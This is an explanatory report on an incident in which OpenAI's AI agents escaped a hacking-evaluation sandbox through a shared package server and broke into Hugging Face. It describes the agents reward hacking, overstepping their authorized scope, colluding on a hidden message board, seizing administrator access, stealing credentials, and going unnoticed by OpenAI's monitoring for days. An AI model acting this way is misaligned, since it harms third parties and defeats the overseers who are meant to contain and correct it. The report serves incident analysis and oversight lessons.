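# OpenAI's week-long delay in detecting its agents' break-in at Hugging Face

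## What was OpenAI testing when its agents broke out?

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents escaped their test environment during a hacking test run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and download AI models and datasets. The break-in ended on July 13. Hugging Face announced it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI did not establish that the agents were its own until July 20.

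An agent here is an AI model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a command line or a way to install software. Each agent counted below is a separate run of a model, so one model can run as thousands of agents at the same time. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, in this case how well it can hack. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep such a test away from other systems and the internet. AI companies routinely run hacking tests because they need to know what a model can do before they decide which safeguards to release it with. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, calls OpenAI's testing "totally normal" in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*.

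### A hacking test with the filters off

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that university researchers in the United States and Germany designed with some help from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks, each of which starts from a real, known bug: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Chrome and related browsers, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the program and an input that triggers the bug. It must turn the bug, which by itself may only cause a crash, into an attack that runs code the attacker has no right to run. As proof, it must bring back a flag, a secret string stored where only a successful attack should be able to reach it.

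Under the published rules, a correct flag counts only if the agent obtained it through the assigned bug. Another AI agent, acting as judge, reads the record of the run and decides whether the flag came from that bug or from some shortcut. When Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it had found a different way in for the other 90. Anyone who read the paper in May could therefore have known that models look for other ways in under this test, although in those runs the other ways in were in software that the agents had permission to attack.

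OpenAI's public products run behind classifiers, automatic filters that block dangerous hacking requests. With the filters on, ExploitGym shows very little of what a model can do. When Wang and colleagues tried it with GPT-5.5, the filters stopped every attempt at an exploit, in 88% of cases before the agent had used a single tool. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement on July 21 that it ran the test without the filters to find out the most its models could do. That was a reasonable way to measure capability, but it meant that containing the agents depended almost entirely on the sandbox, especially since OpenAI was not running its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning on these evaluations either.

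OpenAI also let its agents run far longer than the benchmark's designers did. Wang and colleagues stopped most runs after two hours. Many of OpenAI's runs lasted several days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out this outside review at OpenAI's offices.

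### Two models and one shared server

The agents in the attack ran on two models. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally and has identified only as "Internal Model 1", and the other 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The public can use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not in the unfiltered form that OpenAI was testing. Internal Model 1 is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI wrote in its technical report of August 26 that it differed in its training, which aimed at persistence and working with other agents. OpenAI at first called it a "pre-release model", which suggested that it was the next product, but clarified a week later that it was a research prototype the company had never meant to release.

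The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a package server, its internal copy of Artifactory, a JFrog product that fetches software packages and stores them for reuse. The server had internet access so that it could download the packages. The agents shared the server, so each one could see what the others had been fetching and leave text for them to find.

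This led to the message board, an improvised channel on the package server where supposedly isolated agents exchanged notes. Agents had built an earlier board during training in May, but it was lost in early July when OpenAI rebuilt the server after an outage. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas, starting what became the main board of the attack. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

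### The break-in, and how many agents it took

The agents used previously unknown flaws in the package server to reach the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks. They looked for passwords and access keys that Hugging Face's users had left exposed online, and on July 10 one agent posted 14 working ones to the message board. Between July 11 and 13, agents got progressively deeper into Hugging Face's systems by using these and flaws in the systems themselves. By OpenAI's count, agents ran their own code on 41 production workers, the servers that process the datasets users upload. The agents also took more passwords and keys, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on the company's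 platform.

Much of the press mistakenly described the attacker as one rogue agent. Scientific American wrote of "an autonomous agent" that escaped. Axios ran the headline *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, though the article itself mentions a combination of models. The mistake is understandable, because Hugging Face could see only its own side of the attack and had itself described an "autonomous AI agent system". *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the attacker, which also calls the attacker "the agent".

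OpenAI's records show that many agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those went on to take part in the attack. Each agent was a separate run with its own sandbox, and no single run contained the whole attack. One agent found the exposed passwords, another was the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and several others spent much of their time assigning tasks. A few agents read the board, wrote that the activity was unethical and stayed out of it, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

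Experts disagree about whether to call the agents "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the word is wrong because the agent did what OpenAI had asked and merely cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word if it means behaviour far from what OpenAI intended, without implying a malicious goal. Hobbhahn's view is more convincing, because the agents' instructions limited them to the assigned bug, and agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face lay outside what the user had authorised.

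### What the agents were after

An agent's motive can only mean what it wrote in its reasoning and what it then did. OpenAI concluded from this evidence that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". It treats the episode as an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend.

Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the stated motives of 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. For about 60, the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

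Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right flag for their tasks without attacking anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, so they expected a judge to go through their records and reject any flag that had not come from the assigned bug. They looked for a way to fool the judge, and reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the scorer's code or the records of earlier runs. OpenAI's version of the test had no such judge, so an agent could have passed by handing in its flag, and the break-in gained the agents nothing.

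The split of 60 to 30 deserves only moderate trust. The aims overlapped heavily, with 97 of the 100 agents showing some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol, other runs of which had taken part in the attack, did the labelling. Even so, their explanation fits the circumstances better than OpenAI's, because an agent convinced its task has no solution gains little by trying to steal one. The two accounts are also closer than they look. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account from the same day as the technical report, OpenAI grants that most agents already had the correct flag, and that in many cases their beliefs about the grader kept them working on Hugging Face.

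There is little disagreement that unsolved tasks set the agents off. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wang and colleagues had warned in May that some of the bugs might be impossible to exploit, and Wijk and colleagues cite the benchmark designers' estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. That is more than the 22% that were unsolved, and the most likely reason is the missing judge: if OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, a task with an unexploitable bug would still count as solved whenever an agent got the flag by another route.

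OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on a task and were more likely to turn up on the message board the longer they were allowed to reason. They had been trained to keep going, and they had days to work but no legitimate way to succeed, so the package server was one of the few options they had left.

### Alert, escalation, detection and attribution

An alert is an automatic warning from a monitoring tool, which a person must then assess. On June 27, for example, OpenAI received an alert that something was scanning its research network. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

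On July 5, after agents had overloaded the package server, a warning was escalated to incident responders, who had the authority to stop the activity. OpenAI took the server offline the same day.

OpenAI says it detected a problem in its own systems on July 19. An alert about unusual activity involving the package server led responders to the ExploitGym agents that day, and the responders began shutting down the runs.

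Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, can come well after detection. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it had detected the intruder and was already repairing the damage, but it still did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI linked its own agents to Hugging Face on July 20.

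## How long did OpenAI fail to notice?

OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but the public did not yet know how late the company had found out. On July 24, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI had noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the attack and called the FBI, and put the delay at "at least a week". Shorter versions of the story soon followed, including Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* and Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*.

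According to the table of events in OpenAI's August 26 technical report, the alert that led OpenAI to its agents came on July 19. That was 11.5 days after the agents got onto the internet, 8.3 days after they first took data from Hugging Face, and 5.9 days after their last known action in the attack. OpenAI did not connect its agents with Hugging Face until July 20.

### Who told Reuters what

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, was the only insider at either company who gave Reuters dates under his own name. He said that the intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13, and that the two companies first communicated about it on or around July 20. He said he could not speak to what had happened at OpenAI, so his account does not include when anyone there noticed the intrusion.

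Reuters based its account of events inside OpenAI on unnamed sources. Two said the agent had tried to break out of its test environment around July 9. Two said OpenAI realised that its own agent was responsible only after July 16, when Hugging Face published its announcement. Two said OpenAI staff had spotted clues in internal logs on the weekend of July 18 and 19. Reuters did not say whether these were the same two people each time, so the account may rest on between two and six sources.

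The number of sources behind the remaining claims varied:

- Four people said that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.
- Three people supported Wolf's date for the first contact between the companies.
- Three people described earlier strange behaviour by OpenAI's agents, such as notes on how to escape the company's restrictions.
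- One person said that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests.
- One person said that Hugging Face had already called the FBI when OpenAI got in touch.

Two sources are few for a claim as serious as the delay, but other evidence supports much of what Reuters wrote. Hugging Face said in its July 16 announcement that it had reported the attack to law enforcement agencies. It did not name the FBI, but its statement makes the claim about the FBI more credible than it would be with only a single unnamed source. A post on X by Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, quoted by Fox Business, also supports July 20 as the date of first contact. After OpenAI's admission on July 21, he wrote that his company had spent "the past 24 hours" working closely with OpenAI's team.

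Reuters said it could not establish what had made OpenAI search its logs, or whether the earlier strange behaviour was related to the attack.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were. OpenAI's statement to Fox Business mentioned "speculative details" in circulation and promised a technical report in the coming weeks, but it did not name an error either. These denials therefore gave readers no reason to doubt any particular date.

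### The dates in OpenAI's report

The table gives the main events in UTC, which is seven hours ahead of San Francisco in July. Most entries come from OpenAI's report, but the entry for the last recovered action comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which Schneier quotes.

| Event | Date and time (UTC) | Time before OpenAI's alert |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet after the package server's rebuild | July 8, 00:06 | 11.5 days |
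| Agents first take data from a Hugging Face worker | July 11, 04:38 | 8.3 days |
| Agents first run commands on a Hugging Face worker | July 11, 16:07 | 7.8 days |
| Last action that Hugging Face recovered | July 13, 14:14 | 5.9 days |
| Hugging Face announces the attack | July 16 | about 3 days |
| OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert | July 19, 12:03 | – |
| OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | July 20 | – |
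| OpenAI admits responsibility in public | July 21 | – |

The longest figure, 11.5 days, is how long OpenAI's containment had been failing before the alert. The first page the agents reached was a public bug tracker for an open-source project. Opening it did no harm, but it meant that the agents had got online from a test that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had started using the rebuilt server less than two days earlier, after agents compromised the old one, and had restarted its hacking evaluations only on July 7.

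For the break-in itself, 8.3 days is the better measure because it starts when Hugging Face first lost data. Counting from the first commands gives 7.8 days, but the agents had obtained passwords and keys from Hugging Face's systems about eleven hours earlier.

The shortest figure, 5.9 days, is the most favorable to OpenAI because it excludes the duration of the attack itself. OpenAI also did nothing to end the attack. The last recovered action came after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face therefore noticed and responded within about 2.4 days of first losing data. The comparison is not quite fair to OpenAI, because Hugging Face was looking at damage to its own systems, but it shows that the attack could be noticed while it was happening.

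July 13 is the date of the last action that Hugging Face could recover from its own records and from logs on an outside server that the agents had used as a base. The agents did not stop work that day, and ExploitGym agents were still running inside OpenAI on July 19. OpenAI's table has no entries between 09:16 on July 13 and the alert six days later, so the public record is thinnest for the days when OpenAI was failing to notice the break-in.

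All of these figures measure time up to the alert, when OpenAI still saw no sign of a connection with Hugging Face. OpenAI says it found the connection on July 20 but does not give an hour. The discovery came 8.8 to 9.8 days after the agents first took data from Hugging Face, and 6.4 to 7.4 days after their last recovered action.

Responders began shutting down the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's systems and created a new administrator account on the package server.

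### What "a week" measures

Reuters' figure of "at least a week" runs from July 9, when the agent first tried to break out according to two of its sources, to July 16, when Hugging Face announced the attack. It is a minimum because Reuters' sources said only that OpenAI realised its role some time after the announcement. Counting to OpenAI's later date of July 20 gives about 11 days.

The words "at least" were already missing from Reuters' own headline, which said that OpenAI "did not notice for a week" and which iTnews kept for *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Fox Business went further and wrote that it "wasn't until July 16" that OpenAI realised one of its agents was the source. If OpenAI's report is accurate, that cannot be right, because on July 17 OpenAI was still contacting Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Engadget was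 more careful about the end of the period, but it attributed the July 9 date of the attempt to break out to OpenAI's records, whereas Reuters got that date from two people.

A month later, Forlini (2026) used the phrase with another meaning, writing in the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the breach until "a week after the event happened". This week runs from roughly the end of the attack, on July 13, to July 20, when OpenAI made the connection. It is close to the 6.4 to 7.4 days calculated above. Forlini's week and Reuters' week overlap by only about three days.

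"A week" is still a fair shorthand that doesn't exaggerate the delay. Only the count from the end of the attack to the alert is clearly under seven days, and most of the others are longer. Because the delay can be counted in several ways, a precise figure needs a stated start and end. It is accurate to say that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible about a week after the attack ended. Saying that OpenAI took a week to notice the attack understates the delay, because the attack began more than eight days before the alert.

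### Where the accounts differ

Accounts disagree most clearly on the number of agents. Reuters, like much of the press, wrongly described a single agent. It had little chance of knowing better, because OpenAI did not reveal the message board until August 5, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference.

OpenAI missed several days of coordinated activity by hundreds of agents, much of it on a server that the company had just rebuilt because of earlier misuse. Reuters' account suggests that a single program slipped past staff who had too much data to watch. The number of agents doesn't affect the length of the delay.

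The start dates of July 8 and July 9 are consistent because they refer to different events. On July 8, agents reached the internet through the package server. On July 9, according to OpenAI, one agent took control of the virtual machine that housed its sandbox, and a second agent did the same later that night. This fits what Reuters' sources said about an attempt to break out. Hugging Face's reconstruction also begins on July 9, at 02:28, with the agents' activity on the outside server, two days before they got into Hugging Face. The alert came 10.4 days after that activity began, or 11.5 days if counted from July 8.

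Time zones can add to the confusion. The first internet access was at 00:06 UTC on July 8, which was still the afternoon of July 7 in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. A source who remembered local dates could in good faith give a different day from the one in OpenAI's table.

Reuters and OpenAI also give different accounts of how the company found out, but both are probably true. Reuters' sources said staff spotted clues in logs, while OpenAI says a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders who receive an alert usually go on to read the logs. The alert would also explain why OpenAI searched them, which Reuters had been unable to establish. It came at 5:03 a.m. San Francisco time on Sunday, within the weekend that Reuters' sources had named. The accounts would conflict only if staff had found the clues on Saturday, and Reuters did not say which day they found them.

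According to OpenAI, however, the agents set off the alert by attacking the company's own infrastructure, in activity that played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If they hadn't attacked OpenAI's systems that weekend, the company would have had to discover the break-in some other way, which might well have taken longer.

A smaller conflict concerns when the two companies first spoke. Wolf and three of Reuters' sources said July 20, but OpenAI's enquiry as a customer came earlier. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, listed dates from the Black Hat talk and put the enquiry on July 16, the day of the announcement. OpenAI's written report gives July 17 and is more reliable because it explicitly places the contact on the day after the announcement. Wolf may have meant the first conversation about OpenAI's own role, in which case his date is correct.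 Fox Business wrongly reported July 20 as the date of the first communication of any kind.

The earlier contact shows that OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face for about two days before the alert but did not suspect its own agents. Anyone at OpenAI who read the announcement would have learned that the attacker was an autonomous AI system working through many short-lived sandboxes.

OpenAI's spokeswoman may have meant the single agent or the date of first contact by "several inaccuracies". Correcting either would not have shortened the delay. OpenAI's own report supports Reuters on the most important point and shows a longer delay than Reuters could establish.

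Some of the dates are better supported than others. Wolf confirmed the dates of the attack on the record, and Hugging Face's logs show when it ended. Evidence from both companies supports July 20. OpenAI is the only source for the exact time of the alert. METR and Redwood Research did not examine the alert, because OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Forlini. A month before OpenAI published its table, Reuters' two sources had placed the discovery on the same weekend, which is the closest there is to outside confirmation.

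## How was the break-in traced to OpenAI?

On July 19 and 20, Hugging Face and OpenAI were investigating the same agents without knowing it. They realized this on July 20, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials (passwords and access keys) among files that its agents had stored outside the company. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two because of the attack. OpenAI had found its misbehaving agents through an alert in its own systems, but it needed Hugging Face's evidence to establish that these agents were the intruders.

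### The alert at Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security data, most of which is harmless noise. The company said on July 16 that this system had exposed the intrusion by correlating signals, that is, by linking several weak warnings to a single attack. Hugging Face only hinted in the announcement that the warning had been slow to reach anyone.

On July 27, Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a detailed timeline of the attack. In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, an analysis of the timeline for the security firm SecureLayer7, Hatagale writes that the system had correlated the signals but had not rated the alert as critical or paged the staff on call. Hatagale calls this "an escalation bug, not a blind spot". ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) describes the same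 failure. However, noze concludes from the timeline that nobody put the signals together during the attack. Hatagale and ZenML are probably right, because their version fits what Hugging Face had said on July 16.

None of these summaries gives the time of the first alert, but it probably went unanswered for part of the weekend. The break-in lasted from early on Saturday, July 11, to Monday afternoon, and by noze's daily counts about two thirds of the recovered actions fell on the Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that a serious signal now "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that its weekend alerts had not worked that way before.

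Hugging Face may have had some warnings before the agents got in. According to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, its defences blocked numerous attempts over several days without anyone responding, and the agents kept trying until they succeeded. Security systems often file a blocked attempt as routine information because the defence worked. Many blocked attempts in a short time are more serious, and Kaspersky recommends automatically raising the priority of such alerts as their volume grows.

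The security team found that the agents had come in through the system that processes users' datasets. The team shut down the vulnerable part and cut off internal network access, according to ZenML. Hugging Face then rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.

### A detailed record with no name attached

While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base, according to the timeline extracts skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face matched these logs against records from its own systems to reconstruct individual commands. It had more than 17,000 recorded events by July 16, and the interactive replay it later published contains 17,613 actions.

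Nobody could read that many actions in a few days, so the investigators gave the work to AI models. They first tried commercial ones, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hatagale and noze identify the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

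Hugging Face said the analysis took hours instead of days. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things* says it took about a day, compared with three or four without AI. Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* says it took about an hour, which is hard to reconcile with either account. SANS is a better source than Vectra AI because it co-wrote a post-mortem with input from Hugging Face's response team.

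Even with this record, Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. It wrote on July 16 that the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model without restrictions. Both guesses were reasonable but wrong. OpenAI had been testing its own models with the filters off, a possibility few investigators would have considered.

The agents had also used other people's accounts, so anyone who traced the owners would have reached bystanders. There is no sign that the agents chose these accounts to hide OpenAI's role. Their first Hugging Face credentials belonged to ordinary users. The outside server ran an application that an unrelated customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open. The agents stored files in an account on another platform, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", using a credential that the account's owner had leaked.

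Hugging Face reported the attack to the authorities before it had any contact with OpenAI about it. Its July 16 announcement mentions the report, and OpenAI's first enquiry came a day later. The source who told Reuters about the call to the FBI gave the same order of events. The attacker had still not been publicly identified on July 20. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published that day, attributed the attack only to an "AI agent framework".

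### From a customer's question to an alert

Like many other AI companies, OpenAI uses Hugging Face, and on July 17 it wrote as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. The question was routine, since the announcement had advised users to replace their access tokens and Hugging Face was still working out whether the agents had reached any customer data. OpenAI does not report that either side suspected its models then.

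On July 19, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual identity-related calls, which are requests that a program makes to prove who it is or to obtain permissions. The calls involved accounts connected with the package server. Responders traced them to an ExploitGym run, but nothing yet pointed to Hugging Face.

Working backwards, OpenAI's responders found that agents in an earlier ExploitGym run had sent a secret key from the package server to an outside site. A file from that run led them to the account on Organization 1, where the agents had kept credentials and other material for their attacks between July 9 and 13. OpenAI preserved the files, and on July 20 the responders found Hugging Face credentials among them.

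That discovery alone did not prove that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, because OpenAI's responders could see that the agents held credentials but not everything the agents had done with them. The responders contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke the credentials before anyone else found and used them.

### The evidence that matched

Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its response to the attack. According to Willison's summary of the Black Hat talk, this was when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. In its written report, OpenAI says only that the overlap made it "possible" that the companies were investigating one incident.

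The caution is justified because Hugging Face had also been replacing credentials as a precaution, so an invalid credential did not by itself show that an attacker had used it. Some of the credentials used in the attack had also been exposed on the internet, where a second, unrelated attacker could have found them. According to OpenAI, however, Hugging Face had already identified these two as stolen.

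Hugging Face then supplied two more matches from its own investigation, which had found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same account on Organization 1. An unrelated attacker was unlikely to have used the same storage account and left traces of a server inside OpenAI's research network, even if it had picked up the same leaked credentials. By the end of July 20, the two companies had good reason to treat the incidents as one, and OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility the next day.

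Hugging Face accepted the conclusion after studying its own evidence for another week. In its July 27 timeline, it attributed the attack to an agent "driven by a combination of OpenAI models". Its agreement matters because it held the logs of the break-in and had no obvious reason to accept a false explanation from OpenAI.

Hugging Face might have been able to identify OpenAI sooner from the server name. It had most of the recovered actions by July 16, so the name may already have been in its records when it announced that it did not know which model was responsible. ZenML says that the agents searched the web and Hugging Face for names they had seen in their own environment, which may be how the server name got into the records. But a server name in an attacker's records could just as well belong to another victim, and the agents had in fact broken into this OpenAI server too. Neither company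 has said when Hugging Face first noticed the name or knew whose it was.

The data the agents took was another clue. The only customer content they reached was in five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, an older benchmark from the same research group. Answers to an AI hacking test would be useful to someone running the test, but of little use to an ordinary criminal. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that Hugging Face may not have recognised this by July 16, because it was still assessing the effect on customers. The company did not describe the customer content until the July 27 timeline.

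### Did OpenAI find out because Hugging Face went public?

Reuters' sources were right that OpenAI realised its role only after Hugging Face's announcement, but the timing does not show that the announcement was the reason.

OpenAI's public statement of July 21 called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", as quoted by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body. Hugging Face's system raised the first alert and OpenAI's own tool raised the second, so Vectra AI's account of the disclosures is fair in saying that both companies' teams caught the activity independently. As a description of how the break-in was solved, though, it gives OpenAI too much credit, because the evidence that tied the agents to the attack came from both companies.

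For the first two weeks, outsiders had little information. On July 29, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, complained that OpenAI had published much less than Hugging Face. A fuller explanation came in the Black Hat talk and then in the technical report of August 26.

If the report is right that the agents set off the July 19 alert by attacking OpenAI itself, the company would probably have traced the break-in even without the public announcement. The alert would still have led responders to the ExploitGym agents, then to the storage account and the Hugging Face credentials in it. OpenAI would have had to ask Hugging Face to replace those credentials, and Hugging Face's investigators could have given the same answer in private, because Hugging Face had detected and investigated the attack.

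If Hugging Face had not investigated, OpenAI would have found it harder to trace the break-in. The storage account also held material about Hugging Face's cloud systems, so responders would have had reason to be suspicious. But they would have had to tell Hugging Face about the break-in themselves, without a second set of logs to confirm it.

The announcement could still have helped indirectly. By July 19, OpenAI knew that autonomous agents had attacked Hugging Face, and knowing this makes responders more likely to take strange behaviour by their own agents seriously. In June, on-call staff had seen no need to stop an ExploitGym run that triggered an alert. When another alert led to ExploitGym on July 19, responders began shutting the runs down within hours.

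The announcement is only one possible explanation for the faster response in July. Agents had also taken over the package server and caused an outage early that month, and what they were doing on July 19 was more serious than the scanning that set off the June alert. Only the responders' messages and notes from that weekend could show whether anyone was thinking of Hugging Face before the credentials were found, and OpenAI has not published them. The outside review by Wijk and colleagues covers June 26 to July 13, a longer period than Fortune reported, but it ends six days before the July alert.

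## Which warnings did OpenAI have before the attack?

OpenAI's staff noticed agents breaking their restrictions three times before the attack on Hugging Face: around May 26, on June 27 and on July 5. OpenAI has not reported taking any action after the first warning. After the second, the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI responded to the third by rebuilding the package server, but the company restarted its hacking evaluations two days later and agents were soon back on the internet.

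### The sighting in late May

The message board grew out of two broken tasks in training, where a model attempts many tasks and OpenAI rewards the attempts that succeed. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive but had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server, but accidentally saved a file there in the process. On May 12, another agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

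Other agents came across notes like this from May 13 and began adding their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because the shared login OpenAI had given them for installing software also let them save files. On May 26, agents got onto the internet through a flaw in the package server, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed "instances of disallowed internet access".

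OpenAI has published almost nothing else about this sighting. It has not named the team or said whether the team told anyone responsible for security. It is also unclear which internet access the team saw. On May 26, other agents were acting on Hugging Face with other people's access keys by misusing a web cache, a service that gave some runs controlled access to web pages. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) covers that earlier activity.

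The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* therefore goes slightly too far in stating that OpenAI knew in late May that models were exploiting a flaw to get online. One team knew that agents were online when they should not have been. It is not public whether that team knew how the agents had got online, or whether anyone above it knew that they were.

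Nobody could have predicted the attack on Hugging Face from what the team saw, because a note asking for a missing file looks harmless and OpenAI trains some of its models to work together through an official tool. But when an agent gets online from a run that should have no internet access, the sandbox has failed, whatever the agent does next. That part of the warning was clear enough to pass on to the people in charge of the sandboxes.

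The team saw the board about two weeks before OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model. According to Willison, that training began on June 11, and the model had access to the package server and to the messages that earlier models had left there. OpenAI describes Internal Model 1 in nearly the same words, so this was probably the same model. Internal Model 1 was behind most of the attack and made the most use of the board.

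### The scan on June 27

By June 17 the agents were holding two-way conversations. On the evening of June 26 they found a flaw that let them gain administrator access through the shared login, and they used that access to create their own administrator accounts on the package server.

The alert about network scanning came the next day. Agents were checking which machines would respond and what services they offered. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a "network pivot", a stepping stone to other machines. On-call staff still advised that the run could continue.

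OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons. They may have thought an alarm was normal for this kind of test, since ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software and the scan took place inside OpenAI's own research network. But none of the agents' assigned tasks required scanning the network. The responders had also learned that agents meant to work in isolation were exchanging messages. Even without knowing what the messages contained, they had good reason to pause the run until someone had read them.

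This is the hardest of the three decisions to defend. In May, a team had seen some odd behaviour in training. By June 27, responders had received an alert, traced it to a particular test and identified the server the agents were misusing.

The responders seem to have missed the most serious part, which was that agents had obtained administrator access the evening before the alert. OpenAI first mentions finding evidence of this access in its account of July 5, where it writes that responders found it "this time". On June 29, two days after the decision to let the run continue, agents ran their own code on the package server for the first time.

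The agents' own records contained evidence of the takeover. Wijk and colleagues asked to see the transcript of the agent believed to have gained administrator access first. It showed that the agent had also discovered a bulletin board that agents working on different tasks had built to help one another. Anyone who had read that transcript on June 27 would have learned about both the takeover and the cooperation. Without automatic monitoring, however, someone would have had to find it among a very large number of transcripts.

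### The outage and the repair

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the package server. Responders discovered the takeover while restoring service the next day and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. They had found an unauthorised user account, storage areas that should not have existed, and new scripts that could run commands on the server. Later that day they took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

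This time the warning was unmistakable, and OpenAI acted on it quickly. It had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 UTC on July 6, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. It stopped giving new runs the shared login, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and restricted the kinds of request agents could send to the server. On July 6 it also reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker.

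The repair had some effect. OpenAI lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server on July 6. But the server was still online and the agents still shared it, so another flaw could again let them get out and communicate with each other.

Rebuilding the server removed the old messages but did not change the model. OpenAI had trained Internal Model 1 while agents could use the old message board and get online through the package server. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them and sometimes earned rewards for it. The model could have learned from this training that shared systems were worth searching for a way out or for other agents.

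The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not consider this possibility because they did not realize that the agents were cooperating. OpenAI writes that neither the message board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was "apparent" to them at the time. Yet others at the company already knew about the board. A team had seen it in May, and responders had identified it eight days before they opened the July incident.

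On July 7, OpenAI approved restarting experiments. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at around 21:00 UTC that day, and agents got back onto the internet about three hours later. Their data include only agents that later used the message board, so other runs may have started earlier on July 7. Either way, the new arrangement lasted less than a day after the hacking tests resumed. By 16:01 UTC on July 8, agents were writing messages to each other again.

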